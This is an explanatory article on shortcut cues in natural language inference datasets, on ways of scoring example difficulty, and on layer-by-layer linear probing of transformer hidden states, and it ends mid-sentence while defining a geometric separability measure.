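# Where neural networks represent dataset difficulty: layer-by-layer probing of natural language inference examples with shortcuts

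## What makes an inference example difficult, and what is a shortcut?

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. For years it was among the main tests of whether a computer system understands language. Neural networks score highly on the standard NLI datasets, but part of that success comes from surface cues that correlate with the right answer, and researchers have built further datasets on which those cues fail. These networks process text in a sequence of layers, so researchers can look for the layer at which a difficult example begins to differ from an ordinary one. They usually do this by probing, which means freezing the network, recording its internal vectors at each layer and training a small classifier on them.

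The premise "The judge was paid by the actor", from *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019), can illustrate all three labels.

- Entailment: "The actor paid the judge." If the premise is true, this is true as well.
- Contradiction: "Nobody paid the judge." The two sentences cannot both be true.
- Neutral: "The actor paid the judge in cash." The premise leaves the means of payment open.

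Most NLI models learn the task from two crowdsourced datasets. The Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI), published in 2015, takes its premises from image captions, so they are short and describe visible scenes. The Multi-Genre NLI corpus (MNLI), published in 2018, takes its premises from several kinds of writing and speech. Together the two datasets hold about 943,000 training examples. According to *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020), crowdworkers received a premise and one of the three labels, and wrote a hypothesis to fit. People who write thousands of sentences this way fall into habits that a network can learn.

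### Cues in the hypothesis and word overlap

A shortcut is a surface cue that lets a model predict a dataset's labels without the reasoning the task is meant to test. Two shortcuts get the most attention in the NLI literature.

The first shortcut uses only the hypothesis. A crowdworker who needs a contradiction can easily write one by negating the premise, so the word "not" appears often in contradictions. A model can learn this pattern and answer without reading the premise. To measure how well this works, researchers train a model on hypotheses with the premises removed. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) did this in *Adversarial NLI* with RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, and compared it with the same model given both texts. Their paper also introduced the ANLI dataset, on which random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

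| Training data | Input | SNLI | MNLI (matched) | ANLI round 1 | ANLI round 2 | ANLI round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI and MNLI | premise and hypothesis | 92.6% | 90.8% | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% |
| SNLI and MNLI | hypothesis only | 71.8% | 62.0% | 33.1% | 29.4% | 32.2% |
| SNLI, MNLI, FEVER and ANLI | premise and hypothesis | 92.6% | 91.0% | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |
| SNLI, MNLI, FEVER and ANLI | hypothesis only | 71.4% | 60.2% | 49.7% | 46.3% | 42.8% |

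FEVER is a fact-checking dataset recast as NLI, and "matched" means that the MNLI test genres also occur in the MNLI training data. A hypothesis-only model, which never sees the premise, answers more than 70% of SNLI examples correctly. The patterns it relies on do not carry over to ANLI, where a hypothesis-only model trained on the older datasets scores at chance. But ANLI has patterns of its own, and adding its training data raises the hypothesis-only score on round 1 to 49.7%. On rounds 2 and 3, the full model scores only two or three points higher than the hypothesis-only model, which Nie and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of the test sets.

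The second shortcut is word overlap between the two texts. If every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, a model can guess entailment and usually be right. In the MNLI training set, McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 examples that support this rule and 261 that contradict it. Of those 261, 133 have a negation in the premise that the hypothesis lacks (premise "I don't care", hypothesis "I care"). A model could handle these with one extra rule about negation and keep the overlap rule for everything else. The overlap rule also fails if the roles in the worked example are swapped. The premise "The actor was paid by the judge" does not entail "The actor paid the judge", although the words overlap exactly as before.

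The cue may not depend on words. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) reports on models fine-tuned on meaning graphs instead of sentences. The graphs of "The scientist advised the judge" and "The judge advised the scientist" share most of their variables, and the paper conjectures that a model could learn to match variables as it would match words.

### How researchers build hard test sets

McCoy and colleagues built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to test the overlap shortcut directly. The dataset covers three versions of it, each a special case of the one before:

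- Lexical overlap: assume that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. This fails on "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor".
- Subsequence: assume that a premise entails any unbroken run of its words. This fails on "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced".
- Constituent: assume that a premise entails any complete phrase in its parse tree. This fails on "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept".

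For each of the three versions of the rule, HANS has five sentence templates on which the rule gives the right label and five on which it gives the wrong one. Each of these thirty subcases has 1,000 generated sentence pairs, for a total of 30,000 examples. All examples in a subcase have the same label, which matters later for probing. The vocabulary is controlled so that either noun could plausibly perform either action, so no pair can be solved by judging which event is more likely. HANS uses only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because the line between neutral and contradiction was often unclear for these sentences.

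After training on MNLI, BERT, the Google language model that set the standard in 2018, labelled nearly all of the entailment half of HANS correctly and failed on most of the other half. In that other half, it got 39% on conjunctions ("The actor and the doctor saw the artist" paired with "The actor saw the doctor") and 0% on simple swaps of subject and object. In *UNMASK* (2026), a newly trained BERT-base, the smaller of the two standard BERT sizes, scored 84.6% on MNLI and 52.4% on HANS. The HANS score is near chance because it averages a half where the shortcut works with a half where it fails, and this hides a very regular error. On the lexical-overlap pairs where the right label is non-entailment, the same model scored 9.5%, with a spread of almost ten points either way.

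The Stress Tests, from *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (2018), cover a wider range of weaknesses. Some alter existing examples without changing the label, for instance by appending a stock phrase that adds word overlap, a negation or length. Others test a skill, such as reasoning about numbers or recognising antonyms. Nie and colleagues' RoBERTa, trained on all their training data including ANLI, reached 80.6% on numerical reasoning, compared with 28.8% for an earlier system, but scored between 60% and 70% on the negation and word-overlap tests.

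In ANLI (Adversarial NLI), crowdworkers write examples meant to fool a model. A worker sees a passage and a target label, writes a hypothesis, and immediately learns what the model predicted. If the model was right, the worker tries again, up to five times in round 1 and ten in later rounds. If it was wrong, two other people check the label and a third breaks ties. Only confirmed errors enter the development and test sets, while the training set also includes examples the model got right. Round 1 used a large BERT model trained on SNLI and MNLI. Rounds 2 and 3 used ensembles of RoBERTa models, with the previous round's data added to their training. Round 3 also drew passages from news, fiction, speech transcripts and how-to guides as well as Wikipedia. The share of attempts that ended in a confirmed error fell from 18% in round 1 to about 8% in round 2.

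Williams and colleagues had an expert tag all 3,200 development examples by the reasoning each one requires. Numerical reasoning fell from 41% of examples in round 1 to 20% in round 3, as one would expect if the models in later rounds had learned from the earlier tricks. In every round, about 60% of examples required knowledge from outside the passage or a judgement of plausibility. One round 1 hypothesis is that *Toolbox Murders* is both 41 and 15 years old. It counts as entailed because the passage mentions a 1978 film and its 2004 remake, and the annotator was writing in 2019.

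Another way to get a hard test set is to select it from the original data. One method trains a hypothesis-only classifier and keeps the test examples it gets wrong. SNLI-Hard was built this way, and the RoBERTa model that scored 92.6% on all of SNLI scored 84.7% on it. *HypoNLI* (2020) instead finds word patterns that tend to occur with a particular label. An example is easy if the patterns in its hypothesis point to the correct label and hard if all of them point to other labels. The two groups together contain 2,087 pairs from the SNLI test set, though their sizes depend on how the patterns are extracted. Such splits are useful for probing because the hard and easy examples have the same source, the same style and roughly the same length, whereas ANLI's passages are much longer than SNLI's captions.

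A shortcut-breaking example is one on which following the shortcut gives the wrong label. Half of the examples in HANS are built this way, whether or not any model fails on them. In NLI, an adversarial example is one that somebody wrote or selected because a model got it wrong. (In image recognition the term usually means a picture with tiny perturbations.) Some adversarial examples also break a shortcut. One ANLI passage says that melee weapons are used in hand-to-hand combat, by contrast with ranged weapons, and the hypothesis says they are good for both; the words overlap heavily and the model answered entailment. Other adversarial examples have nothing to do with shortcuts of this kind. In one, the model apparently did not connect "assassination" with "laid waste to". Whether an example is adversarial also depends on which model was used to collect it. BERT scores zero on the ANLI round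 1 test set because the set consists of its own mistakes, while RoBERTa with the same training data gets 47.6%.

### Three definitions of difficulty

Membership in a hard set is a crude measure of difficulty because it only sorts examples into two groups. Researchers have proposed at least three ways to score the difficulty of each example.

Human disagreement needs no model at all. The ChaosNLI dataset adds 100 human labels to each of 1,500 examples from SNLI and as many from MNLI. If $p_y$ is the share of annotators who chose label $y$, the entropy

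$$H = -\sum_y p_y \log_2 p_y$$

is 0 when everyone agrees and about 1.58 bits when the three labels split evenly. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, found that large language models are more accurate where this entropy is low. They also read through 40 MNLI predictions of Llama 3.1 405B, concentrating on those marked wrong, and found some room for interpretation in every one. In one case 31 of the 100 annotators sided with the model. An older approach, by Lalor, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Deep Learning Performance through an Examination of Test Set Difficulty*, estimated each item's difficulty from patterns of human responses with methods from psychometrics. Networks were likelier to get the easy items right, and with more training data they learned those sooner than the hard ones.

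A definition by training dynamics looks at how a model behaves while it learns. After each of $E$ passes over the training data, one records the probability the model gives to the correct label $y$ of an example $x$. The mean,

$$\text{confidence}(x, y) = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_e(y \mid x),$$

is the example's confidence, and the variance of the same probabilities is its variability. High confidence with low variability makes an example easy to learn. Low confidence with low variability makes it hard to learn, meaning that the model gets it wrong from start to finish. Where variability is high the example is ambiguous, and the model keeps changing its answer. The hard-to-learn region contains many labelling errors. The ambiguous region contributes most to good performance on new data, so a study that lumps the two together as "difficult" mixes examples of very different kinds.

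The third definition comes from information theory. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, start from the observation that encrypting a text removes none of its information in Shannon's sense, yet makes the text useless to a model that cannot decrypt it. They therefore measure only the information that a given family of models $\mathcal{V}$, such as BERT, can use:

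$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X).$$

The first term is the model family's best achievable uncertainty about the label without the input, and the second its best achievable uncertainty with it. For a single example the corresponding quantity is pointwise $\mathcal{V}$-information, or PVI:

$$\mathrm{PVI}(x \to y) = -\log_2 g[\varnothing](y) + \log_2 g'[x](y).$$

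Here $g'$ is the model fine-tuned normally, and $g$ is the same model fine-tuned on empty inputs, so that it learns only how common each label is. With three equally common labels, the first term is 1.58 bits. If $g'$ gives the correct label a probability of 0.95, the PVI is about 1.51; at 0.02, it is about −4.06. A low or negative value marks a hard example. BERT's predictions started to go wrong at around 0.5 bits, or a probability of roughly 0.47 for the correct label when labels are balanced.

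The measure also quantifies the shortcuts. For BERT-base on SNLI, the full input provided between 1.06 and 1.31 bits of information on average, depending on the label, and the hypothesis alone provided between 0.55 and 0.59. The words that premise and hypothesis share, with all others masked, provided 0.42 bits for entailment but only 0.18 for neutral. Shuffling the word order barely reduced the amount of information.

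The definitions agree on average. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that examples with higher annotator agreement have higher PVI, and that PVI tracks confidence closely. But the definitions can disagree on single examples. One of BERT's ten hardest SNLI test pairs is "Women enjoying a game of table tennis" with "Women are playing ping pong", which has a PVI of −8.7 bits. Few human readers would hesitate over it, but the two sentences share few words, and entailment without word overlap is the hardest type for BERT. Another pair on the list has a laughing woman in the premise and the hypothesis that she is not laughing, but an annotator mistakenly labeled it entailment. The definitions can also disagree in the other direction. Madaan and colleagues show an MNLI example on which Llama's answer matches the official label, while most of the 100 annotators preferred a different one.

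PVI is also defined only for examples from the same distribution as the data used to fine-tune the model, and the same sentence can have a different PVI in a different dataset. With a model fine-tuned on MNLI, PVI measures the difficulty of MNLI examples, but applying it to an adversarial set such as HANS with the same model falls outside that definition.

### Layers, hidden states and the classifier head

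BERT, RoBERTa and Llama are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention mixes information from other tokens into each token's vector, and a small network then transforms each vector separately. The vector for token $i$ after layer $\ell$ is its hidden state, $h_i^{(\ell)}$. BERT-base has 12 layers, and each hidden state has 768 numbers.

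Training has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict missing or upcoming words in a large body of text. In fine-tuning, it learns a specific task from labelled examples, such as those in MNLI, which normally changes the weights in every layer. A pretrained BERT and a BERT fine-tuned on MNLI therefore produce different hidden states for the same sentence, so a claim about "layer 8" is ambiguous unless we know which model it is about.

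To get a label out of the network, fine-tuning adds a classifier head. BERT places a special classification token, usually called the CLS token, at the start of every input, and the head reads that token's hidden state after the last layer $L$. In its simplest form it computes

$$\hat{p} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W h_{\mathrm{CLS}}^{(L)} + b\right),$$

where $W$ and $b$ are learned weights and the softmax function turns three scores into three probabilities. In Llama and similar models each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so the last token is the one that has access to the whole input. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) accordingly puts the head of an MNLI-trained Llama 2 on the last token, and counts both neutral and contradiction as non-entailment when it tests the model on HANS. One can also do without a head: Madaan and colleagues gave their models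 a multiple-choice prompt and took the answer letter to which the model assigned the highest probability.

A linear classification head can use only information that a linear function can extract from the last layer. A linear probe is a similar classifier that researchers train on the output of any layer, without changing the network.

### How newer models score

The strongest models no longer fail on these sets the way BERT did. In 2020, GPT-3 was not much above chance on ANLI. By late 2024, Madaan and colleagues found that the larger Llama and Mistral models far outperformed a fine-tuned BERT on ANLI's third round, though none, including Llama 3.1 405B, exceeded 70%. The best models reached 80 to 90% on some of the study's other NLI benchmarks. All the models needed at least one worked example in the prompt to do reasonably well, and gains levelled off at about ten examples.

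Those were base models, without the later training that turns a language model into an assistant, and stronger systems have appeared since, so the 70% is best read as a lower bound on what the models of 2025 and 2026 can do. Directly comparable scores for those models are scarce, partly because developers lost interest in the task. Madaan and colleagues knew of only one large language model, GPT-3, whose release paper reported an NLI result. The older failures still matter for studying layers because much of that work uses BERT and models of its generation, and a BERT-base trained on MNLI today fails in the same way.

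### Four questions about layers

McCoy and colleagues point out that BERT scores 0% on examples with swapped subjects and objects, even though the same pretrained model does well at matching verbs to their subjects in number. It could hardly do that without distinguishing subjects from objects, so the network seems to contain the information it needs. They attribute the failure to the training data, which gave the model too little reason to use this information.

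The question of where difficulty is represented can have several answers for a single example. Suppose BERT wrongly answers that the premise "The actor was paid by the judge" entails the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge".

1. At which layer can a classifier tell hard examples from easy ones? A membership probe, which predicts the group an example belongs to, might succeed very early, and it might do so because HANS sentences have a peculiar style.
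2. At which layer does the network settle on its answer? Researchers read off a provisional answer after each layer and look for the point after which it stops changing, known as the prediction depth. The answer it settles on here is the wrong one.
3. At which layer does the correct label become readable? A label probe, trained to predict the right NLI label, might find non-entailment in a middle layer even though the network's output is entailment. It might also find it nowhere.
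4. Where is the shortcut cue itself encoded? That the premise contains every word of the hypothesis is a fact about the input, and the network could register it in one layer and let it decide the answer in another.

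## How is linear separability measured at each layer?

Researchers usually train one linear probe per layer and compare the scores to find the layer at which hard examples separate from easy ones. Membership probes and label probes differ only in what they predict. Neither kind measures prediction depth, which depends on the network's own answer.

### The procedure

A layer holds one vector for each token, so the first step is to reduce each example to a single vector. One can take a single token, usually the CLS token in BERT and the last token in Llama, or average over all $T$ tokens:

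$$\bar h^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} h_i^{(\ell)}.$$

Whether a probe uses the CLS vector or the averaged vector can change the layer at which a property seems to appear. Before BERT's first layer, the CLS vector is the same for every input because attention has not yet mixed in information from the other tokens, so a probe on it can do no better than guess the most common class. The averaged vector already depends on which words the example contains, so a probe on it may detect a "not".

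The next step is to freeze the network, run every example through it once and store the chosen vector from each layer. For 10,000 examples and BERT-base, the stored vectors take up about 0.4 gigabytes. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, one of the papers that introduced the method, Alain and Bengio (2016) recommend storing the vectors because probe training passes over the data many times. They could run about 100 images per second through their network, but read 6,000 per second from disk.

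*RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) splits the stored examples, using about 64% to train each probe, 16% to tune it and 20% to test it, and repeats everything with five random splits. It also standardises each coordinate by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation of the training examples alone, so no information about the test examples leaks into the probe.

For each layer separately, one fits a logistic regression. The probe computes $p(y \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)_y$, and training looks for the weights that minimise

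$$\mathcal{L}(W, b) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid h_i) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert W \rVert^2.$$

The first term is the cross-entropy loss. An example adds 0.05 to the sum if the probe gives its correct label a probability of 0.95, and 3.9 if the probability is 0.02. The loss is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. The second term penalises large weights. Without it, if a probe separated the training points perfectly, scaling up its weights would keep lowering the loss. Gao and colleagues try 100 values of $\lambda$ at each layer, keep the one with the highest accuracy on the tuning examples, and refit the probe on the training and tuning examples together.

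The last step is to score each probe on the held-out test examples and plot the scores against depth. Researchers who report a best layer should choose it using the tuning examples, since the highest of a dozen test scores is partly luck. The easy and hard groups in *HypoNLI* contain 2,087 pairs, so a test set of one fifth would contain about 417. At 80% accuracy, the standard error on 417 examples is about two percentage points, so a one-point lead of layer 8 over layer 7 is weak evidence that the groups are more separable at layer 8.

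Accuracy is a poor score when the groups differ in size. If 10% of the examples are adversarial, a probe that calls everything ordinary is right 90% of the time. Many studies therefore report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher probe score $s$ than a randomly chosen negative one:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-}\sum_{i \in +}\sum_{j \in -}\left(\mathbf{1}[s_i > s_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{1}[s_i = s_j]\right).$$

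If two hard examples score 0.9 and 0.4 and two easy ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the hard example scores higher in three of the four hard-easy pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5 regardless of the group sizes. AUROC also needs no decision threshold, which helps when researchers train a probe on one dataset and test it on another. The scores may all shift up or down on the new dataset but keep their order, in which case accuracy can fall to chance while the AUROC stays high.

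Random splits can also mislead. They put sentences from every HANS template into both the training and the test set, and each template has a single label, so a probe can succeed by recognising templates. Holding out whole templates prevents this. When Gao and colleagues similarly kept all statements about the same subject in the same part of the split for a dataset of factual statements, their probe's lead over xRFM, a more complex nonlinear method, shrank from 1.94 percentage points to 0.01.

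### How accuracy changes with depth

Alain and Bengio probed image classifiers. In ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, they placed a probe on the input and after each of 16 blocks of layers. Probe error fell from 99% at the input to 31% after the last block, with only one rise, from 76% to 77%. They found the same steady improvement in a second large network, Inception v3, and concluded that linear separability increases with depth.

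This may seem odd, because a layer cannot add information about the input. If $X \to Y \to Z$ is a chain in which each variable depends only on the one before, then

$$I(X; Z) \le I(X; Y),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, so a later layer has at most as much information about the class as an earlier one. Probe accuracy can still rise because later layers arrange the information in a way that a linear classifier can use. The encrypted text in Ethayarajh and colleagues' argument for $\mathcal{V}$-information is an extreme case of the same thing. A failed probe therefore does not show that the information is absent.

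Part of the rise in linear separability across ResNet-50 may come from the later probes having more inputs. Alain and Bengio averaged each channel over the image, which left 256 numbers per image after the first block and 2,048 after the last. The extra inputs cannot explain the whole rise, because the probes' error also fell from 77% to 51% across six blocks that all had 1,024 channels. This problem does not arise in BERT and similar models, because every layer has the same width.

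They also found that, in a small network for recognising handwritten digits, untrained layers with random weights reduced the probe error from 8% to 2%. A rise in linear separability with depth may therefore come partly from the architecture. Measuring how much requires running the same probes on an untrained copy of the network, a baseline that many studies leave out.

Probe accuracy also does not rise with depth for every property. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 language models, from BERT-base to models with 8 billion parameters, for two properties of individual words. Inflection, such as past tense or plural, was about equally easy to read at every layer, with accuracies in English near 90 to 100%. The word's base form, such as "walk" for "walked", was easy to read in early layers and became harder with depth, with accuracy in Turkish dropping from 95%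 to 25%.

The difference probably arises because Alain and Bengio's probes predicted the same classes that the network had learned to output, and training pushes the last layer to make those classes linearly separable. In a BERT trained on MNLI, a label probe should therefore improve towards the last layer on ordinary examples. Training does not reward separating hard examples from easy ones, so a membership probe's accuracy could peak at any layer.

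### When any labels are separable

Researchers often use "linearly separable" loosely, to mean that a linear probe does well on held-out examples. Strict linear separability is a different property. With labels $y_i = \pm 1$, it requires a hyperplane, given by $w$ and $b$, that puts every point on its correct side:

$$y_i\,(w^\top h_i + b) > 0 \quad \text{for all } i.$$

This concerns only the given points. If there are few enough of them, it holds for any labels at all, including random ones.

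Thomas Cover worked out how few in 1965. His theorem applies to $N$ points in general position, which in a plane means that no three lie on a line. Let $D$ be the number of adjustable weights in the classifier, including the bias. The number of ways to label the points so that a hyperplane can separate them is

$$C(N, D) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{D-1}\binom{N-1}{k}.$$

The proof adds one point at a time. Every separable labelling of the first $N$ points extends to at least one labelling of $N+1$ points. It extends to two if some separating hyperplane can pass exactly through the new point, because a slight tilt then puts that point on either side. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point uses up one weight, so this happens for $C(N, D-1)$ labellings, and

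$$C(N+1, D) = C(N, D) + C(N, D-1).$$

For four points in a plane, $D = 3$ and the formula gives 14 linearly separable labellings out of 16. If the points are the corners of a square, the two exceptions are the labellings in which diagonally opposite corners have the same label and adjacent corners have different labels.

Dividing by the $2^N$ possible labellings gives the probability that random labels are separable:

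$$P(N, D) = 2^{-(N-1)}\sum_{k=0}^{D-1}\binom{N-1}{k}.$$

This is also the probability of getting at most $D-1$ heads in $N-1$ tosses of a fair coin. BERT-large has hidden states with 1,024 numbers, so a probe that separates two groups has $D = 1{,}025$ weights. For 2,000 points, there are 1,999 tosses, with a mean of 999.5 heads and a standard deviation of 22.4. The limit of 1,024 heads is about 1.1 standard deviations above the mean, so the probability is 0.87. For 3,000 points, it is practically zero.

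| Points | Probability that random labels are separable |
|---|---|
| 1,025 or fewer | 1 |
| 2,000 | 0.87 |
| 2,050 | 0.50 |
| 2,100 | 0.14 |
| 3,000 | below $10^{-60}$ |

NLI probing studies can easily have too few examples to pass this threshold. Training on 64% of the HypoNLI pairs would mean about 1,336 examples. In BERT-base, whose hidden states have 768 numbers, random labels on that many points are almost certain to be separable, so a probe's perfect fit to the easy and hard groups in its training examples would not be evidence about the network. In Llama 3.1 8B, whose hidden states have 4,096 numbers, random labels have an even chance of being separable at 8,194 examples.

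Real hidden states do not quite meet the theorem's conditions. Identical vectors with different labels can never be separated, and CLS vectors are all identical before the first layer. Hidden states may also lie close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions. Li and Subramani found that in the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, a few directions account for 95% of the variance. The theorem does not depend on distances, so it still applies to such points if they are in general position, but the separating hyperplane may depend on tiny differences between them.

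Gao and colleagues tested strict separability directly on the training examples of six datasets, at 28 layers for each. They fitted a support-vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that finds the widest gap between two groups, with a penalty for errors high enough to allow almost none. It made no training errors at 152 of the 168 layers, or 90.5%. The perceptron, a simpler algorithm, did so at 144. Gao and colleagues call the test a diagnostic signal and not a definitive certificate, because the solver did not always converge. But a hyperplane with no errors proves that the training examples are separable even if the solver did not converge, so only the 16 layers where the SVM made errors are uncertain.

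These counts correspond poorly to held-out accuracy. On Common, a dataset of general claims, 24 of 28 layers were separable, but the probes' best-layer accuracy on new examples was only 71.6% to 74.7%, depending on the language model. CounterFact, the dataset of factual statements, had the fewest separable layers, 22, which makes it harder than Common by the strict test. But its best-layer accuracy was higher, from 80.0% to 90.9%.

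Held-out accuracy also depends on the ratio of examples to dimensions. Gao and colleagues varied the number of training examples in 12 settings and compared the measured accuracies with the predictions of a theory based on this ratio. The median rank correlation was 0.86, although they chose the regularisation strength that gave the best match in each setting. Comparisons between datasets, or between models of different widths, should therefore keep the ratio fixed where possible.

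### Control tasks and selectivity

Testing on new examples does not rule out every kind of memorisation. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that predict the part of speech of each word. The same words occur in training and test sentences, so a probe can learn that "dog" is a noun without finding anything about parts of speech in the network. To measure this, they built a control task. They drew a random tag for every word in the vocabulary and gave it to all occurrences of that word. A probe can learn these tags only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. The selectivity of a probe is

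$$\mathrm{Sel} = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{real}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{control}}.$$

They tested this on ELMo, a 2018 language model with two recurrent layers. A linear probe on the first layer scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags, for a selectivity of 26.0. A nonlinear probe with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were about equally accurate on real parts of speech, but the nonlinear one could have reached its score largely by memorising. Reducing it to 10 hidden units raised its selectivity to 16.6 and barely lowered its accuracy. Dropout, then the most popular way to limit probes, did not reliably improve selectivity.

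The control also reversed the ranking of ELMo's first and second layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer (97.2%) than on the second (96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that accuracy was higher on the first layer because word identity, which helps to predict parts of speech, is easier to decode there. Similarly, if a membership probe on NLI examples peaks in an early layer, it may be because the words that mark hard examples are easiest to decode there.

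Comparing the selectivity of linear and nonlinear probes can show whether a property is present in a form that a linear probe misses. Li and Subramani compute, for each layer $\ell$,

$$\mathrm{Gap}_\ell = \mathrm{Sel}_\ell^{\text{nonlinear}} - \mathrm{Sel}_\ell^{\text{linear}}.$$

A positive gap suggests nonlinear structure. In the experiments, the average gap was negative for both inflection and word identity. The nonlinear probe could be more accurate than the linear one, but its advantage was even larger on the random labels.

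The gap matters for difficulty because a linear membership probe could fail even if the network represents both word overlap and the correct label linearly. Suppose a dataset has examples with and without word overlap, and both kinds include entailments and non-entailments. An example breaks the overlap shortcut if it has overlap without entailment or entailment without overlap. These two cases are diagonally opposite corners of a square, so no line can separate them from the other two. The problem disappears on HANS because all its pairs have overlap. But "breaks the shortcut" and "non-entailment" are then the same set of examples, so a membership probe is also a label probe.

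Control tasks do not carry over to NLI as they stand, because an NLI example, unlike a word, rarely occurs twice. One solution is to shuffle the labels among the examples. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), a study of geographical knowledge in language models, does this ten times and averages the results. It also reports how much lower the error is than on the shuffled labels:

$$\mathrm{PER} = 1 - \frac{\text{error on the real task}}{\text{error on the control task}}.$$

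A probe error of 20% against a baseline error of 50% gives a score of 1 − 20/50 = 0.6. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy minus its control accuracy, which is measured on shuffled labels. A probe cannot predict shuffled labels for new examples, so its control accuracy is close to chance. With two equally large groups, selectivity is therefore roughly accuracy minus 50 percentage points and adds little information beyond accuracy.

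A control is more informative if its random labels follow a pattern that the probe might exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning recovers the answer. Patching works more often with states from early in the reasoning than from late in it, so a probe could do well by detecting position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by a mean AUROC difference of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The equivalent of the first control for HANS would be to give all examples in each of the thirty subcases the same random label. If a probe learned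 those labels as well as the real ones, its success on the real ones could come from recognising templates.

Selectivity can be misleading when used to compare probing methods. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a method that prompts the language model for the property instead. It reached 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. By selectivity it would rank worst in the comparison, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions whether accuracy on random labels comes from the probe alone. A probe must identify a word before it can apply a memorised tag, and how easily it can do so depends on the hidden state. Low selectivity is best read as inconclusive. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, likewise says that one cannot tell in this case whether the probe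 used the relevant structure or spurious features.

### Description length

Two probes can reach the same accuracy even if one needs far more data or a far more complex rule. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures this difference in bits. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob. With $K$ equally likely labels, sending $n$ of them takes $n \log_2 K$ bits, or about 1,585 bits for 1,000 three-label NLI examples. If Alice and Bob share a probe that predicts the labels, each example takes only $-\log_2 p(y_i \mid h_i)$ bits, which is small when the probe gives the correct label a high probability. But Bob does not have the trained probe, so the total must include the bits needed to get it to him.

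The online code includes this cost indirectly. Alice sends the first $t_1$ labels without a probe. Both then train the same probe on those labels and use it to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. The total is

$$L^{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid h_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right),$$

where $\theta_i$ are the weights after training on the first $t_i$ examples and $t_S = n$. Voita and Titov start with 0.1% of the data and roughly double the amount each time. A probe that learns quickly gives a short code.

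The variational code charges for the weights directly:

$$L^{\text{var}} = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\Vert\, \pi) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}\left[-\log_2 p(y_i \mid h_i, w)\right].$$

Here $\pi$ is a distribution over the probe's weights $w$ that Alice and Bob agree on beforehand, and $q$ is the distribution after training. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is the length of the message needed to describe the probe. This message is shorter for a simple rule, which keeps $q$ close to $\pi$, than for a memorised list of exceptions.

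Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a nonlinear probe on ELMo. Layer 0 is the word vectors before the recurrent layers.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / random tags | Variational code, real / random (kilobits) | Online code, real / random (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% / 96.3% | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% / 91.9% | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% / 89.4% | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

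At layer 1, the probe's accuracies on real and random tags are less than six points apart, but the random tags take more than five times as many bits to encode. At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags still take more bits. The two codes agree closely, and the online code is easier to use because it only requires training an ordinary probe several times.

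The best layer still depends on the measure. Real part-of-speech tags have the shortest code at layer 1, but the difference in code length between random and real tags is largest at layer 2, where selectivity is also highest. A study that reports a single best layer should therefore specify the measure it used. Description-length probing is still used, for example in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025), but accuracy and AUROC are simpler to compute.

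### A geometric measure

One can also describe how two groups of hidden states lie relative to each other without training a probabilistic classifier. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations*, consider all half-spaces, meaning everything on one side of a hyperplane, that contain every point of a group $A$. They choose the one that lets in the fewest points of the other group $B$, and define

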